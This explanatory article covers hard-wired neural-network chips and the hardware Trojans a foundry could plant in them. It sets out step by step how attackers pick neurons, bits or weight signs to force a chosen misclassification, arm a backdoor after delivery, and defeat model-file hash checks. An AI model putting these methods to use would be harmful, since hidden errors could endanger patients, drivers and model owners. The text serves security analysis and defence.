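The comparison with existing hardware needs more caution. The simulated system produces 249,960 tokens a second, more than 5,000 times the 45 a second that the researchers measured on an H100. The H100 figure is surprisingly low. The model divides most of the weights in each layer into 128 groups, called experts, and uses only four of these groups for each token, so it needs only about 5 billion weights per token, or around 2.6 gigabytes. An H100's memory could supply these more than 1,000 times a second, even for a single user. The simulated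 system also reaches its total by working on up to 216 texts at once, so each user gets roughly 1,160 tokens a second.

### The price of inflexibility

A company that runs a model on GPUs can replace it by loading a new file, but replacing hard-wired weights requires new chips. If users discover that the model gives dangerous answers, the company can filter its output or add corrections in software, but the original weights remain in use until the new chips arrive.

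The HC1 allows small changes through low-rank adapters, which are extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour without altering the original ones. An adapter can give the model a new style or suit it to a particular task, but it cannot turn an old, small model into a new, large one. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and Bajic concedes that it was no longer at the leading edge when Taalas launched the chip.

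Sharing most of the masks makes replacement cheaper. Liu and colleagues estimate that a new set of weights for their design would cost $44.3 million. They estimate that building eight of their systems and running them for three years would cost $186 million without a change of model, or $275 million with two updates, compared with $530 million for 10,000 H100s. This comparison depends on the same doubtful H100 measurement, so it probably overstates the saving.

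An update also has to fit the existing circuit, so it can change the values of the weights but not the number or size of the layers. Liu and colleagues leave such changes to future work. A developer who wants a new architecture (a different arrangement of layers and neurons) would need a new design.

Hard-wiring therefore makes most sense for a model that its owner expects to keep for some time. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* suggests medical and legal systems that change every one or two years, as well as cars, robots and small connected devices. The paper admits that even one or two years may be optimistic for language models, since Meta replaced Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 after three months.

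AMD does not seem to expect hard-wired chips to replace GPUs. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2026 that no single type of chip suits every purpose. She expected GPUs to keep most of the AI chip market because they can adapt to new models, as Kwon Seo-a (2026) reported for iNews24.

### What the foundry can recover

The method in the six-input example also works for a real network. The foundry's engineers can use software to turn the shapes in the layout back into a list of gates and connections, and then follow the wires from one layer of neurons to the next.

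A network built from constant multipliers is harder to read by eye, because design software merges and simplifies the circuits. The engineers can still find the weights by simulating the recovered circuit. If they set one input of a neuron to 1 and the others to 0, the weighted sum equals that input's weight. With ROM, they need to identify the stored bits and work out the order the chip uses them in.

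Liu and colleagues do not test how long it would take to recover 120 billion weights this way. But the design is very regular, with the same neuron circuit repeated across most of each chip, and software generated the wiring from the model file. A company that routinely handles chip layouts should easily be able to reverse that process.

The layout has no labels, so a foundry that recovers a traffic-sign network may see 43 outputs without knowing which one means "stop sign". It can find out by running the network in software on pictures of traffic signs and noting which output responds.

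The layout may also lack some parts of the network. In Liu and colleagues' design, the tables that turn each token into a list of numbers are stored in ordinary memory, so the foundry would not receive them with the layout. They make up a very small share of the model, but it cannot process text without them. A thief would have to copy the tables from a working system or train new ones, which would probably take much less work than training the whole model. The same applies to adapters that the owner loads after manufacture.

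The foundry does not need the training data or the buyer's test data to make the chip, so it is in the same position as the attacker in Clements and Lao's scenario.

The following table compares a hard-wired chip with two alternatives in which the owner loads the weights into memory after manufacture. In the last column, the model file is encrypted and the chip decrypts it while loading it.

| What the foundry knows | Hard-wired weights | Weights loaded later | Encrypted weights loaded later |
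|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's circuit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The network's architecture | Yes | Only if the chip suits just one architecture | Only if the chip suits just one architecture |
| The weights | Yes, except any parts kept in memory | No | No |
| Which model each chip will run | Yes | Usually not | Usually not |
| The training and test data | No | No | No |
| What it would still need to get the weights | Nothing | The model file or access to a working device | The encrypted file and the key |

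Encryption helps mainly against people who intercept the model file or read the memory of a device in use. If the foundry or its testing contractor loads the key, the manufacturer may be able to keep a copy. The chip must also decrypt the weights before it can use them, so a foundry willing to alter the circuit could try to leak the key, as the Trojans in Perez and Pagliarini's test chip did.

A designer cannot simply encrypt hard-wired weights, because the wires do the multiplication. If a second foundry added the wiring layers, the first would not receive the weights, but the second would.

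### Does it matter if the weights are public?

Anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B or gpt-oss 120B. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* also bases its designs on open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. A foundry that recovers such a model from a layout gains almost nothing it could not have found on the internet. If secrecy is the only concern, the objection is sound and applies to all of these designs.

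But the foundry also learns where the model will run. A foundry that makes a GPU may guess that many customers will use a popular model, but each customer can use a different one or switch at any time. With the HC1, the foundry knows before it prints the first wafer that every chip will run the same 8 billion weights for as long as it is in use. It can study how the model responds to different inputs and prepare a circuit change tailored to this model alone.

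The foundry can also see from the layout exactly which version of the model is on the chip. Taalas rounded the published weights to 3 or 6 bits, and a rounded model can give different answers from the original on some inputs. Someone with only Meta's files would have to guess how Taalas did the rounding.

Loading an adapter after delivery makes the foundry's knowledge less complete, because the finished system may respond differently from the model the foundry studied. Most of the computation still uses the original weights, so a small adapter offers much less protection than a model the foundry has never seen.

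### Proprietary models

Many companies keep their weights secret, but a company that sends a foundry a layout with hard-wired weights is handing over the model. The foundry holds the file lawfully, under a contract that limits how it may use the file. But anyone who copies the file there has stolen the model without having to open a chip.

**Example – A stolen layout**

A company has spent $5 million adapting a network to interpret medical scans. It hard-wires the weights into a chip and sends the layout to a foundry, where an engineer copies the file and sells it to a competitor.

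Because the file contains the weights, the competitor can extract them and run the network on GPUs it already owns. If the file contained only the design of an ordinary accelerator, the competitor would need a foundry and a set of masks to use it. The original company still has its files and receives its chips on time, so it may never notice the theft.

The thief gets the quantized weights, which may be less accurate than the originals, but the company considered them good enough to sell.

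*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* presents hard-wiring as a protection against model theft. It estimates that copying a model from an ordinary device costs at most about $2,000, while extracting one from a hard-wired chip would cost at least $50,000. The thief would have to photograph the chip layer by layer and reconstruct the circuit, which could take three to six months. The paper adds that a thief might be able to extract the model more cheaply by measuring the chip's power use.

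This estimate is for someone who has bought or stolen a finished chip. It may be reasonable for a competitor or a customer, but not for the foundry, which already has the drawing that they would be trying to reconstruct. Hard-wiring a model to protect it from customers therefore exposes it to the manufacturer.

The foundry may not be the only other company that learns the weights. Taalas designs its chip around someone else's model. If the owner of a proprietary model used such a service, both the chip designer and the foundry would have the weights. Outside contractors who prepare the layout for manufacture could also obtain them. So could a separate mask shop, if it made the masks for the layers that carry the weights and knew the circuit underneath.

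This may discourage developers of the most valuable models, but Bajic says Taalas chose Llama 3.1 8B because it was small and openly available, so the company could build it into a chip with little organisational effort.

Owners could reveal less to the foundry by hard-wiring only part of a model. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* describes a design that fixes 60–70% of the weights and stores the rest in memory on the chip, and estimates that this would keep 70–80% of the energy saving. The design is meant to let owners update their models, but it would also withhold about a third of the weights from the foundry. The paper does not examine whether a thief could reconstruct the missing weights by further training.

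## How can a manufacturer use the weights to plant a hidden error?

Engineers at a foundry that has the weights can pick an input, calculate every neuron's activation, and work out which few activations they would have to change to get a wrong answer. They then need to add a circuit that makes those changes when that input arrives and otherwise does nothing.

Clements and Lao published this method in 2018 and presented it as the first study of hardware Trojans in neural networks. In their example, someone who profits from sales of a particular drug could tamper with the chip in a diagnostic device so that the device misdiagnoses selected patients.

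### What the attacker knows and wants

The attacker in the study works at the foundry or supplies one of the circuit blocks, and has the hard-wired weights but no training or test data.

The attacker picks one input as the trigger. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer to that input counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the network must give one particular wrong answer, such as reading a handwritten 3 as an 8.

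All other answers have to stay the same, including those for test images the attacker has never seen. The Trojan also has to be small, because a large one would use a noticeable amount of space and power. Clements and Lao therefore try to cause the error by changing as few neurons as possible.

### Splitting the network

The attacker chooses one layer to tamper with, layer l, and splits the network into the layers before it, the layer itself and the layers after it. If F_{a:b} stands for the calculation from layer a to layer b, and L is the last layer, then for the trigger x:

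H_{l−1} = F_{0:l−1}(x)

H_l = F_{l:l}(H_{l−1})

F(x) = F_{l+1:L}(H_l)

The first line gives the activations that reach the chosen layer when the trigger is at the input. The Trojan can monitor these numbers, so it doesn't need access to the image.

The last line shows how the network's answer depends on the output of the chosen layer. The attacker needs a list of changes, p, such that the later layers turn H_l + p into the wrong answer. Most of the entries in p should be zero, because every neuron that changes needs extra hardware.

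Clements and Lao adapted a 2016 technique for making adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that a person would ignore but that make a network misclassify them. The technique, called the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, tries to change as few pixels as possible. Clements and Lao applied it to the activations of layer l instead of to pixels.

### Choosing the neurons

The Jacobian is a table of slopes. It has a row for each neuron in layer l and a column for each class, and each entry is

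J_{i,c} = ∂(score of class c) / ∂h_i

Here h_i is the activation of neuron i, and the score of class c is the value of that class's output neuron. An entry of 3 means a small rise in h_i raises the score by three times as much.

**Example – three neurons and two classes**

Suppose the chosen layer has three neurons, with activations h1 = 1, h2 = 1 and h3 = 0.2. The later layers calculate two scores from them:

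A = 2h1 + h2 = 3

B = h2 + 3h3 = 1.6

The network therefore answers A. The Jacobian is:

| Neuron | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 0 |
| h2 | 1 | 1 |
| h3 | 0 | 3 |

Changing h2 doesn't change the result, because A and B rise or fall together. Raising h3 raises only B. A leads by 1.4, so if the attacker raises h3 by more than 1.4/3, or about 0.47, the network outputs B.

A real layer has thousands of neurons, so the attacker needs a rule for ranking them. Clements and Lao give each neuron a saliency score, which estimates how much the attacker would gain by raising its activation. If k is the class the network currently predicts, the score for an untargeted attack is

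S_i = β1 · |J⁻_{i,k}| + β2 · Σ_{c≠k} J⁺_{i,c}

J⁻ keeps only the negative entries of the Jacobian and J⁺ only the positive ones, with zeros elsewhere. The first term therefore favors a neuron that lowers the score of the current answer, and the second favors one that raises the scores of other classes. The attacker chooses β1 and β2 to set how much each effect counts.

The attacker raises the activation of the neuron with the highest score and runs the later layers again. If the answer is still correct, the attacker recalculates the Jacobian and takes another step, because in a real network the slopes change as the activations change.

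With both constants set to 1, the scores in the example are 0 for h1, 1 for h2 and 3 for h3. The rule correctly picks h3. But h2 still scores above 0 for raising B, although it raises A by the same amount. The method can therefore make a change that doesn't help, and the set of neurons it finds may not be the smallest possible.

Each change is also limited in size. The activation function tanh only produces values between −1 and 1, so a tampered neuron has to stay in that range. ReLU has no upper limit in theory, but a chip stores each activation in a fixed number of bits, so it cannot represent anything above a certain value. When a neuron reaches its limit, the procedure locks it and moves on to others.

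Suppose the attacker in the example can change each activation by at most 0.3. Raising h3 to 0.5 brings B up to 2.5, which is still below A's score of 3. The attacker also has to lower h1 to 0.7, which brings A down to 2.4. With the tighter limit, the attacker has to change two neurons instead of one.

### Aiming for a particular wrong answer

For a targeted attack with target class t, the score has three terms:

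S_i = β1 · |J⁻_{i,k}| + β2 · J⁺_{i,t} + β3 · Σ_{c≠k,t} |J⁻_{i,c}|

A neuron now scores well if raising its activation lowers the current answer, raises the target, or keeps the other classes down. Clements and Lao added a second ranking for this version, which identifies neurons whose activation the attacker should lower.

**Example – a third class**

Suppose there is also a class C, whose score, h1 + 4h3, starts at 1.8. If the attacker raises h3 by just over 0.3, C overtakes A, and an untargeted attack has succeeded.

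An attacker who wants the answer B must change more than h3, because B starts behind C and gains less from every rise in h3. If the attacker raises h3 to 0.7 and h2 to 2, the scores are 4 for A, 4.1 for B and 3.8 for C. Changing h2 was useless with two classes, but it helps here because it lifts B above C.

### Results on digits and photographs

Clements and Lao tested the method on two seven-layer networks. One classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small grey images, with over 99% accuracy. The other classified images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten categories, with over 80% accuracy.

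For the trigger, they used either an image of random noise or an ordinary image taken out of the test set, which would look normal to a person. They tried every layer, repeated each experiment at least 1,000 times and averaged the results.

The attack produced the intended error in 95–100% of cases, depending on the layer and the setting. The networks' predictions for the other test images did not change.

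The researchers report the percentage of the layer's neurons they had to change. The table converts these percentages into approximate numbers of neurons for the case when the triggers are ordinary images and the activation function is ReLU.

| Layer | Digits: neurons in layer | Changed, any error | Changed, chosen error | Pictures: neurons in layer | Changed, any error | Changed, chosen error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
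| 1 | 15,680 | 27 | 28 | 28,800 | 81 | 98 |
| 2 | 31,360 | 25 | 19 | 50,176 | 216 | 266 |
| 3 | 11,760 | 5 | 16 | 18,432 | 66 | 98 |
| 4 | 15,680 | 20 | 14 | 2,048 | 9 | 14 |
| 5 | 5,880 | 2 | 23 | 1,024 | 2 | 9 |
| 6 | 150 | 1 | 3 | 180 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 3 |

The study's best-known figure is 0.03% of the neurons in layer 5 of the digit network, or about two of 5,880. In the results, the untargeted attack, in which any error counts, needed this share. The targeted attack needed 0.39%, or about 23 neurons. The abstract, however, gives the 0.03% figure for classifying the trigger "as a specified class", which is the targeted attack.

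In layers 2 and 4 of the digit network, the untargeted attack needed more neurons than the targeted one. The untargeted attack cannot actually be harder, since every targeted success is also an untargeted success. These are only the sets this procedure found, and a better search would probably find smaller ones. The targeted attack may have done better in these layers because it could also lower activations.

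Later layers needed fewer changes, but they are also small enough for a defender to examine neuron by neuron. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis, Kling and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about the output layer, which has only one neuron per class.

Noise was an easier trigger than an ordinary image. In layer 2 of the picture network, a targeted attack needed about 30 neurons when the trigger was noise and about 266 when it was an ordinary image. The network is probably less certain about noise, so a smaller change is enough to alter its answer.

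Limiting activations also made a large difference. With noise as the trigger, a targeted attack on layer 5 of the digit network needed about 5 neurons with ReLU and about 89 with tanh. The ReLU experiments set no upper limit on activations, so their figures may be too low for a chip that stores activations in 8 bits.

### From software to a circuit

Clements and Lao ran these experiments entirely in software, changing the activations in a simulated network and recording its answers. They sketched two possible circuits as block diagrams and wrote that they "only lay the groundwork" for the hardware. They used the number of changed neurons as a stand-in for the area and power a Trojan would need, which they did not measure.

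That number is only a rough guide to the size of the circuit. Layer 5 of the digit network is convolutional, so it applies the same small sets of weights, called filters, at every position in the image. Its 5,880 neurons come from 120 filters at 49 positions each. A chip might have one circuit per filter and use it 49 times. To change two neurons on such a chip, the Trojan would have to alter the right circuit only at the right moment.

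The circuit that recognises the trigger might also be larger than the one that causes the error. A neuron in layer 5 receives up to 720 activations from the previous layer. A Trojan that compared all of them with the expected values would need a lot of logic. One that compared only a few would be smaller, but other images would be more likely to activate it.

*How exact is the match?*

Clements and Lao suggest a circuit that responds when the activations closely resemble those of the trigger, but they don't define how close the match has to be. If it has to be exact, the unchanged test results are unsurprising, because no other test image would produce exactly the same activations. Those results are weak evidence that a real trigger circuit, with a looser match, would stay inactive on ordinary images.

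Requiring an exact match also makes the attack hard to use. A camera would rarely reproduce the trigger, because the light, the angle and the sensor noise vary between pictures. The attack is more practical where an attacker can send the chip a digital file, for instance by uploading a picture to an online service.

The diagnostic device in the researchers' example is a harder case because each scan is new, so the attacker could not know its exact values when the foundry made the chip. To cause a selected patient to be misdiagnosed, the attacker would have to replace the scan with a prepared file or use a trigger that works on any image containing a certain pattern. *HAMLOCK* describes such pattern-based triggers for an attacker who alters both the model and the chip.

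Other researchers have since tested a neural-network Trojan on a physical FPGA board. *FINN-Tro* (2026) describes extra logic in the last layer of an accelerator that lowered the network's accuracy without changing the weights. This Trojan activates after a certain number of events, whatever the input, and the paper leaves triggers that depend on the input to future work. The experiment therefore confirms that a small circuit can spoil a network's answers in hardware, but not that it can recognise one chosen image.

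### Flipping bits in the weights

Some Trojans corrupt the weights while the chip is running. Most of these attacks are meant to make the network fail in general, which needs less precision than causing a single error.

In *NeuroAttack*, Venceslai, Marchisio and colleagues (2020) flipped random bits in the weights of two networks that recognize digits, with accuracies of 95.5% and 99.1%, and found that both tolerated a large number of flips. They then used the gradients of the network's error to find the most damaging bits, and about 30 flips were enough to ruin both networks. In a network that classifies CIFAR-10 pictures, four flips reduced the accuracy from 79% to about 10%, which is no better than guessing among the ten classes.

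Their Trojan flips these bits only while a trigger is present. The trigger is a pattern of noise that the attacker adds to an image. This pattern pushes the output of one chosen neuron above a level it rarely reaches otherwise, and a small circuit compares the output with that level. The pattern works on many images, which makes it more useful to an attacker than the single image in the 2018 study.

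The researchers checked how reliable the trigger was on 10,000 test images, with and without the pattern:

| Network and position of the chosen neuron | Activated with pattern | Activated without pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, convolutional network, first layer | 10,000 | 0 |
| Digits, convolutional network, second convolutional layer | 7,585 | 5 |
| Digits, fully connected network, first layer | 9,904 | 15 |
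| CIFAR-10 pictures, first layer | 10,000 | 4 |

The pattern for the fully connected network was too faint for a person to notice. But it covered the whole image, so it would be harder to apply in front of a camera than a small sticker, and the attacker would have to change the picture after the camera took it.

Venceslai and colleagues estimate that the Trojan needs 18 transistors for every bit it flips. That comes to 72 transistors for four bits and 540 for 30, plus the circuit that monitors the chosen neuron. They did not build the circuit, as Raptis and colleagues note.

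To find the most damaging bits, an attacker normally needs labelled examples to measure the network's error. The attacker in *NeuroAttack* does not have the training set, but for handwritten digits almost any similar collection would do. A foundry attacking a network for medical scans would have more trouble finding suitable data.

### Setting weights to zero or reversing their signs

Flipping the sign of a weight changes a neuron's sum twice as much as removing the weight. The earlier neuron has the inputs 2, 1 and 3, the weights 0.5, −1 and 0.2, and a sum of 0.6. If a Trojan sets the second weight to zero, the sum rises to 1.6. If it changes that weight to 1, the sum rises to 2.6.

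Frman, Moulood and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Stealthy High-Impact Malicious Hardware Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, compared the two methods in five tests. They searched each network for the weights that did the most damage, first in groups of 100 and then in smaller and smaller groups.

| Network and task | Original accuracy | After zeroing (number altered) | After sign-flipping (number altered) |
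|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, photographs of dates | 91.1% | 65% (7) | 54% (3) |
| Fully connected, heart-disease records | 89% | 56% (4) | 47% (2) |
| Fully connected, pictures of clothing | 88.7% | 83% (12) | 57% (12) |
| Convolutional, pictures of clothing | 92.7% | 56% (6) | 12.8% (2) |
| Convolutional, tissue samples | 91.9% | 59.8% (5) | 42.3% (6) |

On average, zeroing reduced accuracy by 26.7 percentage points and sign-flipping by 48.1. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights reduced it by only 9.3 points. The largest drop came from flipping two signs in a convolutional network, where a single wrong weight can affect a whole layer.

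The heart-disease result is less certain than the table suggests, because the test set contained only 61 patients. One more correct diagnosis would raise the accuracy by 1.6 percentage points.

Frman and colleagues assume that the attacker has no training or test data, but their search measures accuracy on part of the same dataset after every change. A foundry without such data could not run the search as described.

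*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) shows a way around this problem, in which an attacker selects harmful sign bits using only the size of the weights. In image networks, flipping one sign in a filter can stop it from detecting the feature it learned. The study is about memory errors, not Trojans, but the layout alone gives a foundry all the information this method needs.

Frman and colleagues' trigger is a rare combination of signals inside the chip that occurs in about one in 100,000 inputs. A laboratory test would rarely set it off, but a chip processing 30 camera pictures a second would go through 100,000 inputs in just under an hour. The network would therefore soon fail at an unplanned time in ordinary use.

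The researchers used design software to estimate that the Trojan would add about 0.4% to the chip's area and 0.3% to its power use in a 45nm process. They simulated the drops in accuracy and did not test the attack on hardware. They acknowledged that quantization could make sign-flipping more or less effective.

Both designs assume that the chip stores weights as bits, which a Trojan can change before the arithmetic circuits use them. The same method could work on weights in read-only memory. In the design by Liu and colleagues, the position of a wire's end sets the weight, so there is no stored bit to flip. An attacker would instead need a circuit that sends the signal to a different region when the trigger appears.

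### Disabling a network through one neuron

Raptis and colleagues showed that an attacker can cause a similar failure without changing any weights in spiking neural networks, where neurons send short pulses instead of numbers. Their Trojan fits within the area of one neuron. When a specially made input causes that neuron to send a sequence of pulses that it does not send in normal use, the Trojan makes it fire continuously.

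The neuron keeps firing after the input has ended, so the network's answers to later inputs are also unreliable. In *NeuroAttack*, by contrast, the network works normally again on the next clean image. The researchers simulated the attack on digits, hand gestures and spoken numbers, and designed circuits for analogue and digital chips.

Their attacker is a company that supplies the chip and also trains the customer's network, so it has both the data and the weights, which is more information than a foundry would have.

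An attacker who only wants to disrupt a network may not need the weights. In *Hardware Trojans for Confidence Reduction and Misclassifications on Neural Networks*, Grailoo, Leier and Pagliarini designed eight Trojans that require no access to the model, and all eight had the intended effect on MNIST. The weights are most useful to an attacker who wants to cause one particular error without changing anything else.

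### From Trojan to watermark

Clements and Lao then applied the idea to the circuits that calculate activation functions in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Network Operations* (2018). Their *Hardware Trojan Design on Neural Networks* (2019) extended the targets to other computing circuits, according to *A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures* (2019). The attacker still had to analyse the network layer by layer to find a suitable place.

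Clements and Lao later turned the method into a protection against theft. In *DeepHardMark*, they propose that the designer of an accelerator add a hidden change to its circuits before manufacture. The designer also keeps a secret network and a secret input. On a normal chip, the network classifies the input correctly, but on the marked chip it gives a wrong answer the designer chose in advance. If a competitor sells a copy of the chip, the designer can use this answer as evidence of the theft.

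The watermark works in much the same way as the 2018 Trojan, so it gives some idea of how much area and power the earlier circuits would have needed. In *Reliable Hardware Watermarks for Deep Learning Systems*, Clements and Lao (2024) added a watermark to a small accelerator and estimated with design software that it increased the chip's area by 0.054% and its power use by 0.038%. For a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the increase in area was about 1%.

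The method also worked on much larger networks than those of 2018. It succeeded in every test with ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, and in more than 90% of tests with several larger ones. It succeeded in more than 65% of tests with two language models that judge whether a film review is positive.

However, other images can sometimes activate the watermark's circuits, because the circuits respond to the inputs of individual operations. In tests with 1,000 images, the changes in accuracy and in the network's answers stayed below 0.7%, whereas the simulated Trojan in 2018 had caused no changes.

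A foundry would also work under tighter conditions than the designer, who can choose a convenient secret network and add the circuit while the design is still open to changes. The foundry has to attack the network its customer supplies and fit the extra gates into a finished layout. Perez and Pagliarini fitted extra gates into the finished layout of an encryption circuit on a real chip. Clements and Lao simulated their watermark's effect on the networks' answers and did not have a chip made.

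## Can the attack work if the weights are loaded later?

The attack can still work, but the manufacturer loses most of its ability to plan a particular error. Chipmakers build most accelerators before anyone has trained the networks that will run on them. Without the weights, an engineer at the foundry cannot calculate a neuron's activation for a chosen input, as Clements and Lao's 2018 method requires.

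An attacker who tampers with an encryption chip usually knows in advance what the circuit will calculate, because most such chips run a published standard. The survey *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (2025) points out that neural networks have no such standard. Without the weights, the attacker also cannot repeat the search that Venceslai and colleagues made for the few most damaging bits.

Some researchers have therefore designed Trojans that corrupt the output of whatever network the chip runs. Others have designed attacks in which the attacker gets the missing information after the chip is delivered, which requires a second intrusion or an accomplice.

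### Spoiling any network

The attack in *FINN-Tro* starts in FINN, an open-source design program that turns a trained network into a circuit for an FPGA. The attacker can change FINN, for instance as a dishonest developer, but has neither the customer's model nor the training data. When a customer runs the altered program, it adds a small circuit to the layer that calculates the class scores.

The added circuit counts images. In the experiments, it changed the scores either for every fifth image or for all images from the fifth onwards. The researchers ran each version on an FPGA board and measured the accuracy.

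| Change to the scores | Digits, every fifth image | Digits, from the fifth onwards | Pictures, every fifth image | Pictures, from the fifth onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.96% | 92.96% | 84.19% | 84.19% |
| Raise the score of class 3 | 76.20% | 10.12% | 69.80% | 10.00% |
| Swap the scores of two classes | 89.67% | 74.74% | 81.38% | 68.97% |
| Lower the score of class 3 | 91.43% | 84.33% | 83.29% | 78.84% |

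Anyone could have predicted these figures fairly well without knowing the weights. If the Trojan raises the score of class 3 far enough, the chip always outputs 3, which is correct for about one image in ten. Swapping the scores of two of the ten classes makes the correct answers for those classes wrong. That leaves about 80% of the original 92.96% accuracy, or 74.4%, close to the measured 74.74%.

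An attacker who does know the weights can't do much more damage than this. *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* describes Trojans that alter the most sensitive weights of a small image network, and the worst of them reduced its accuracy to 15.2%. But knowing the weights may let an attacker use a smaller circuit. Those Trojans needed at most 136 lookup tables, the basic logic units of an FPGA, while the most damaging *FINN-Tro* version added about 900 to the digit network. The two studies used different boards and networks, so the comparison is rough.

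FINN's own check did not reveal the Trojan because the check simulates one input at a time and resets the circuit before each test, so the counter never reaches five. But a buyer who ran a few hundred labelled images on the finished board would have noticed the worst versions immediately. The experiment therefore does not show that ordinary testing would miss the fault.

FINN also has to read the trained network to build the circuit, so a compromised version could in principle use the weights to choose a trigger. The researchers did not try this.

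*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) presents an attack in which a foundry makes the chip's multipliers wear out early just by changing some of their wiring. A multiplier contains many full adders, small circuits that add three bits. Because 1 + 1 + 0 and 1 + 0 + 1 give the same result, the foundry can swap two of an adder's input wires without changing any answer.

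The swap does change how fast individual transistors age. One common type ages faster while its input is 0, and the new wiring sends zeros to some of these transistors more often. They slow down until some multiplications take longer than the chip's clock allows and give wrong results.

Heidary and Joardar simulated this for a 22nm process. After four years, accuracy had fallen by an average of 51% for networks that classify images, 26% for one that classifies chemical compounds and 14% for a language model that judges whether a text is positive. Accuracy hardly changed at first, because designers leave a timing margin for normal ageing. The simulation set this margin at four years of normal wear, so a chip with a wider margin would last longer. The attacker cannot control which answers go wrong.

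A Trojan can be more selective if it detects the trigger in the image instead of in the network's activations. In *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning* (2020), Hu, Zhao and colleagues put such a Trojan in the memory controller, the circuit that moves data between the memory and the accelerator. The Trojan finds the input image in this data and checks it for a geometric pattern. The attacker doesn't need the model. The attack caused both targeted and untargeted errors.

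An attacker could also use a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern of noise that can mislead many different networks when added to almost any image. Normally a defender can look for the noise in incoming images. Sadi, Talukder and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, showed that a Trojan or other malicious code could evade this check by activating the noise inside the system.

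### Programming the Trojan after delivery

Warnecke and colleagues designed a precise attack for a chip whose future model is still unknown. Using a self-driving car as their example, they divided the attack into four stages:

1. Someone in the supply chain adds a dormant Trojan to the accelerator, with storage for replacement weights and a hidden way to load them.
2. After the chip has gone into a car, the attacker obtains the model that the car uses and works out which weights to replace.
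3. The attacker loads the replacements into the Trojan, for instance during a workshop visit or through a remote update.
4. Whenever the accelerator reads the original weights from memory, the Trojan substitutes the replacements before the calculation starts.

The researchers consider such an attack realistic for governments and multinational companies. Different people could carry out the stages, and the attacker could put the Trojan in every car but arm it in only a few.

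An accelerator has little spare storage, so the attacker wants to replace as few weights as possible. Warnecke and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a traffic-sign network, with a penalty for changing weights. They assumed the attacker did not have the training data, and used 30 photographs of stop signs taken in their own city.

Seven changes were enough to make the network misread 90% of stop signs when the trigger covered 6.25% of the picture. An older method needed 60 changes. When the trigger covered 1% of the picture, the new method needed 617 changes, so a less conspicuous sticker requires a larger Trojan.

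One version of the method needed only two changes, but they were so large that they shifted the scale used for rounding during quantization, which changed nearly every weight in the layer. The Trojan would have had to store almost the entire layer, so the researchers chose the version with more but smaller changes.

They then put the Trojan into the Xilinx DPU, a commercial accelerator, on an FPGA board. The rounded weights made the backdoor less reliable, so they increased the number of replacements to 30. The network then classified 78.15% of stop signs with the trigger as "right of way". With more than 40 replacements, the success rate levelled off at about 83%. Accuracy on ordinary signs was about 94%, the same as for the quantized network without the Trojan.

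According to the paper, the 30 weights are 0.069% of the total, but this seems to mean the total for the last layer. That layer connects 1,024 neurons to 43 outputs, so it has about 44,000 weights, while the whole network has millions.

The Trojan increased the size of the accelerator's circuit by 0.24% and did not slow it down. However, the researchers left out the hidden loading mechanism and put the replacement weights on the board by updating the FPGA's configuration file. An ASIC has no such file, so its Trojan would need rewritable storage and a way to reach it, which would presumably add to the 0.24%. Warnecke and colleagues expect the attack to work on ASICs such as Google's TPU but did not test it on one.

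### Why checking the model file does not help

An owner can check a model file with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file that changes if any weight changes.

**Example – an unchanged file**

A car's model file contains a weight of 0.5. Before loading the model, the car's software hashes the file and confirms that the result matches the value the developer supplied.

The accelerator then reads the weight from memory, and the Trojan replaces 0.5 with −2 inside the chip. The file still contains 0.5, so if the software calculates the hash again, it gets the same value as before.

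Searching the model file for backdoors also fails, because the backdoor exists only while the altered chip is running the model. A developer who runs the file on a trusted computer will get correct answers even for pictures with the trigger.

Warnecke and colleagues suggest shuffling the order in which the chip receives the weights. The Trojan identifies the weights to replace by their position in memory, so with shuffling it would replace the wrong ones or none. This would stop the Trojan from working properly but would not reveal its presence.

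Updating the model offers limited protection. After the researchers trained three networks further on new data, as a developer might for a software update, the backdoor still had a high success rate. If the developer switches to a completely different model, the attacker has to obtain the new model and program the Trojan again.

### Choosing a wrong key

Designers can use logic locking to protect a circuit from the foundry. They add parts that cause errors unless the circuit has the right secret key, which they load after the chips come back.

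In many locking schemes, each wrong key causes errors for only a few inputs, which makes it harder for a thief to find the right key by comparing outputs. In two well-known schemes, a wrong k-bit key affects one in 2^k of the inputs to the locked part, or one in 1,024 for a 10-bit key.

*Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a foundry could choose a wrong key that causes errors mainly on one kind of image. The foundry would secretly make extra chips, load this key and sell them on the grey market. The designer's customers would still receive chips with the right key, so the attack threatens only grey-market buyers.

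The attack requires the layout, which the foundry already has, and a working chip from the open market. The test connections on that chip must still be active so that the foundry can feed inputs to the locked part and read its outputs. To find the key, the foundry keeps all the network's weights fixed and adjusts the key step by step, much as training adjusts a weight.

The researchers simulated accelerators with one locked neuron and tried to spoil recognition of class 1 or class 6. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with averages calculated from the results for each class.

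| Network | Class 1, when attacked | Other classes, average | Class 6, when attacked | Other classes, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, digits | −37.4 | −3.1 | −41.9 | +0.1 |
| ResNet18, pictures | −50.6 | −2.4 | −65.0 | −1.5 |
| ResNeXt29, pictures | −69.5 | −1.7 | −78.6 | −1.7 |

The paper's headline result, an average accuracy loss of 74% for the attacked class and 1.7% for the others, is for ResNeXt29. In the small network, the other classes sometimes lost much more. For example, attacking the digit 1 also reduced accuracy on the digit 9 by 22 points.

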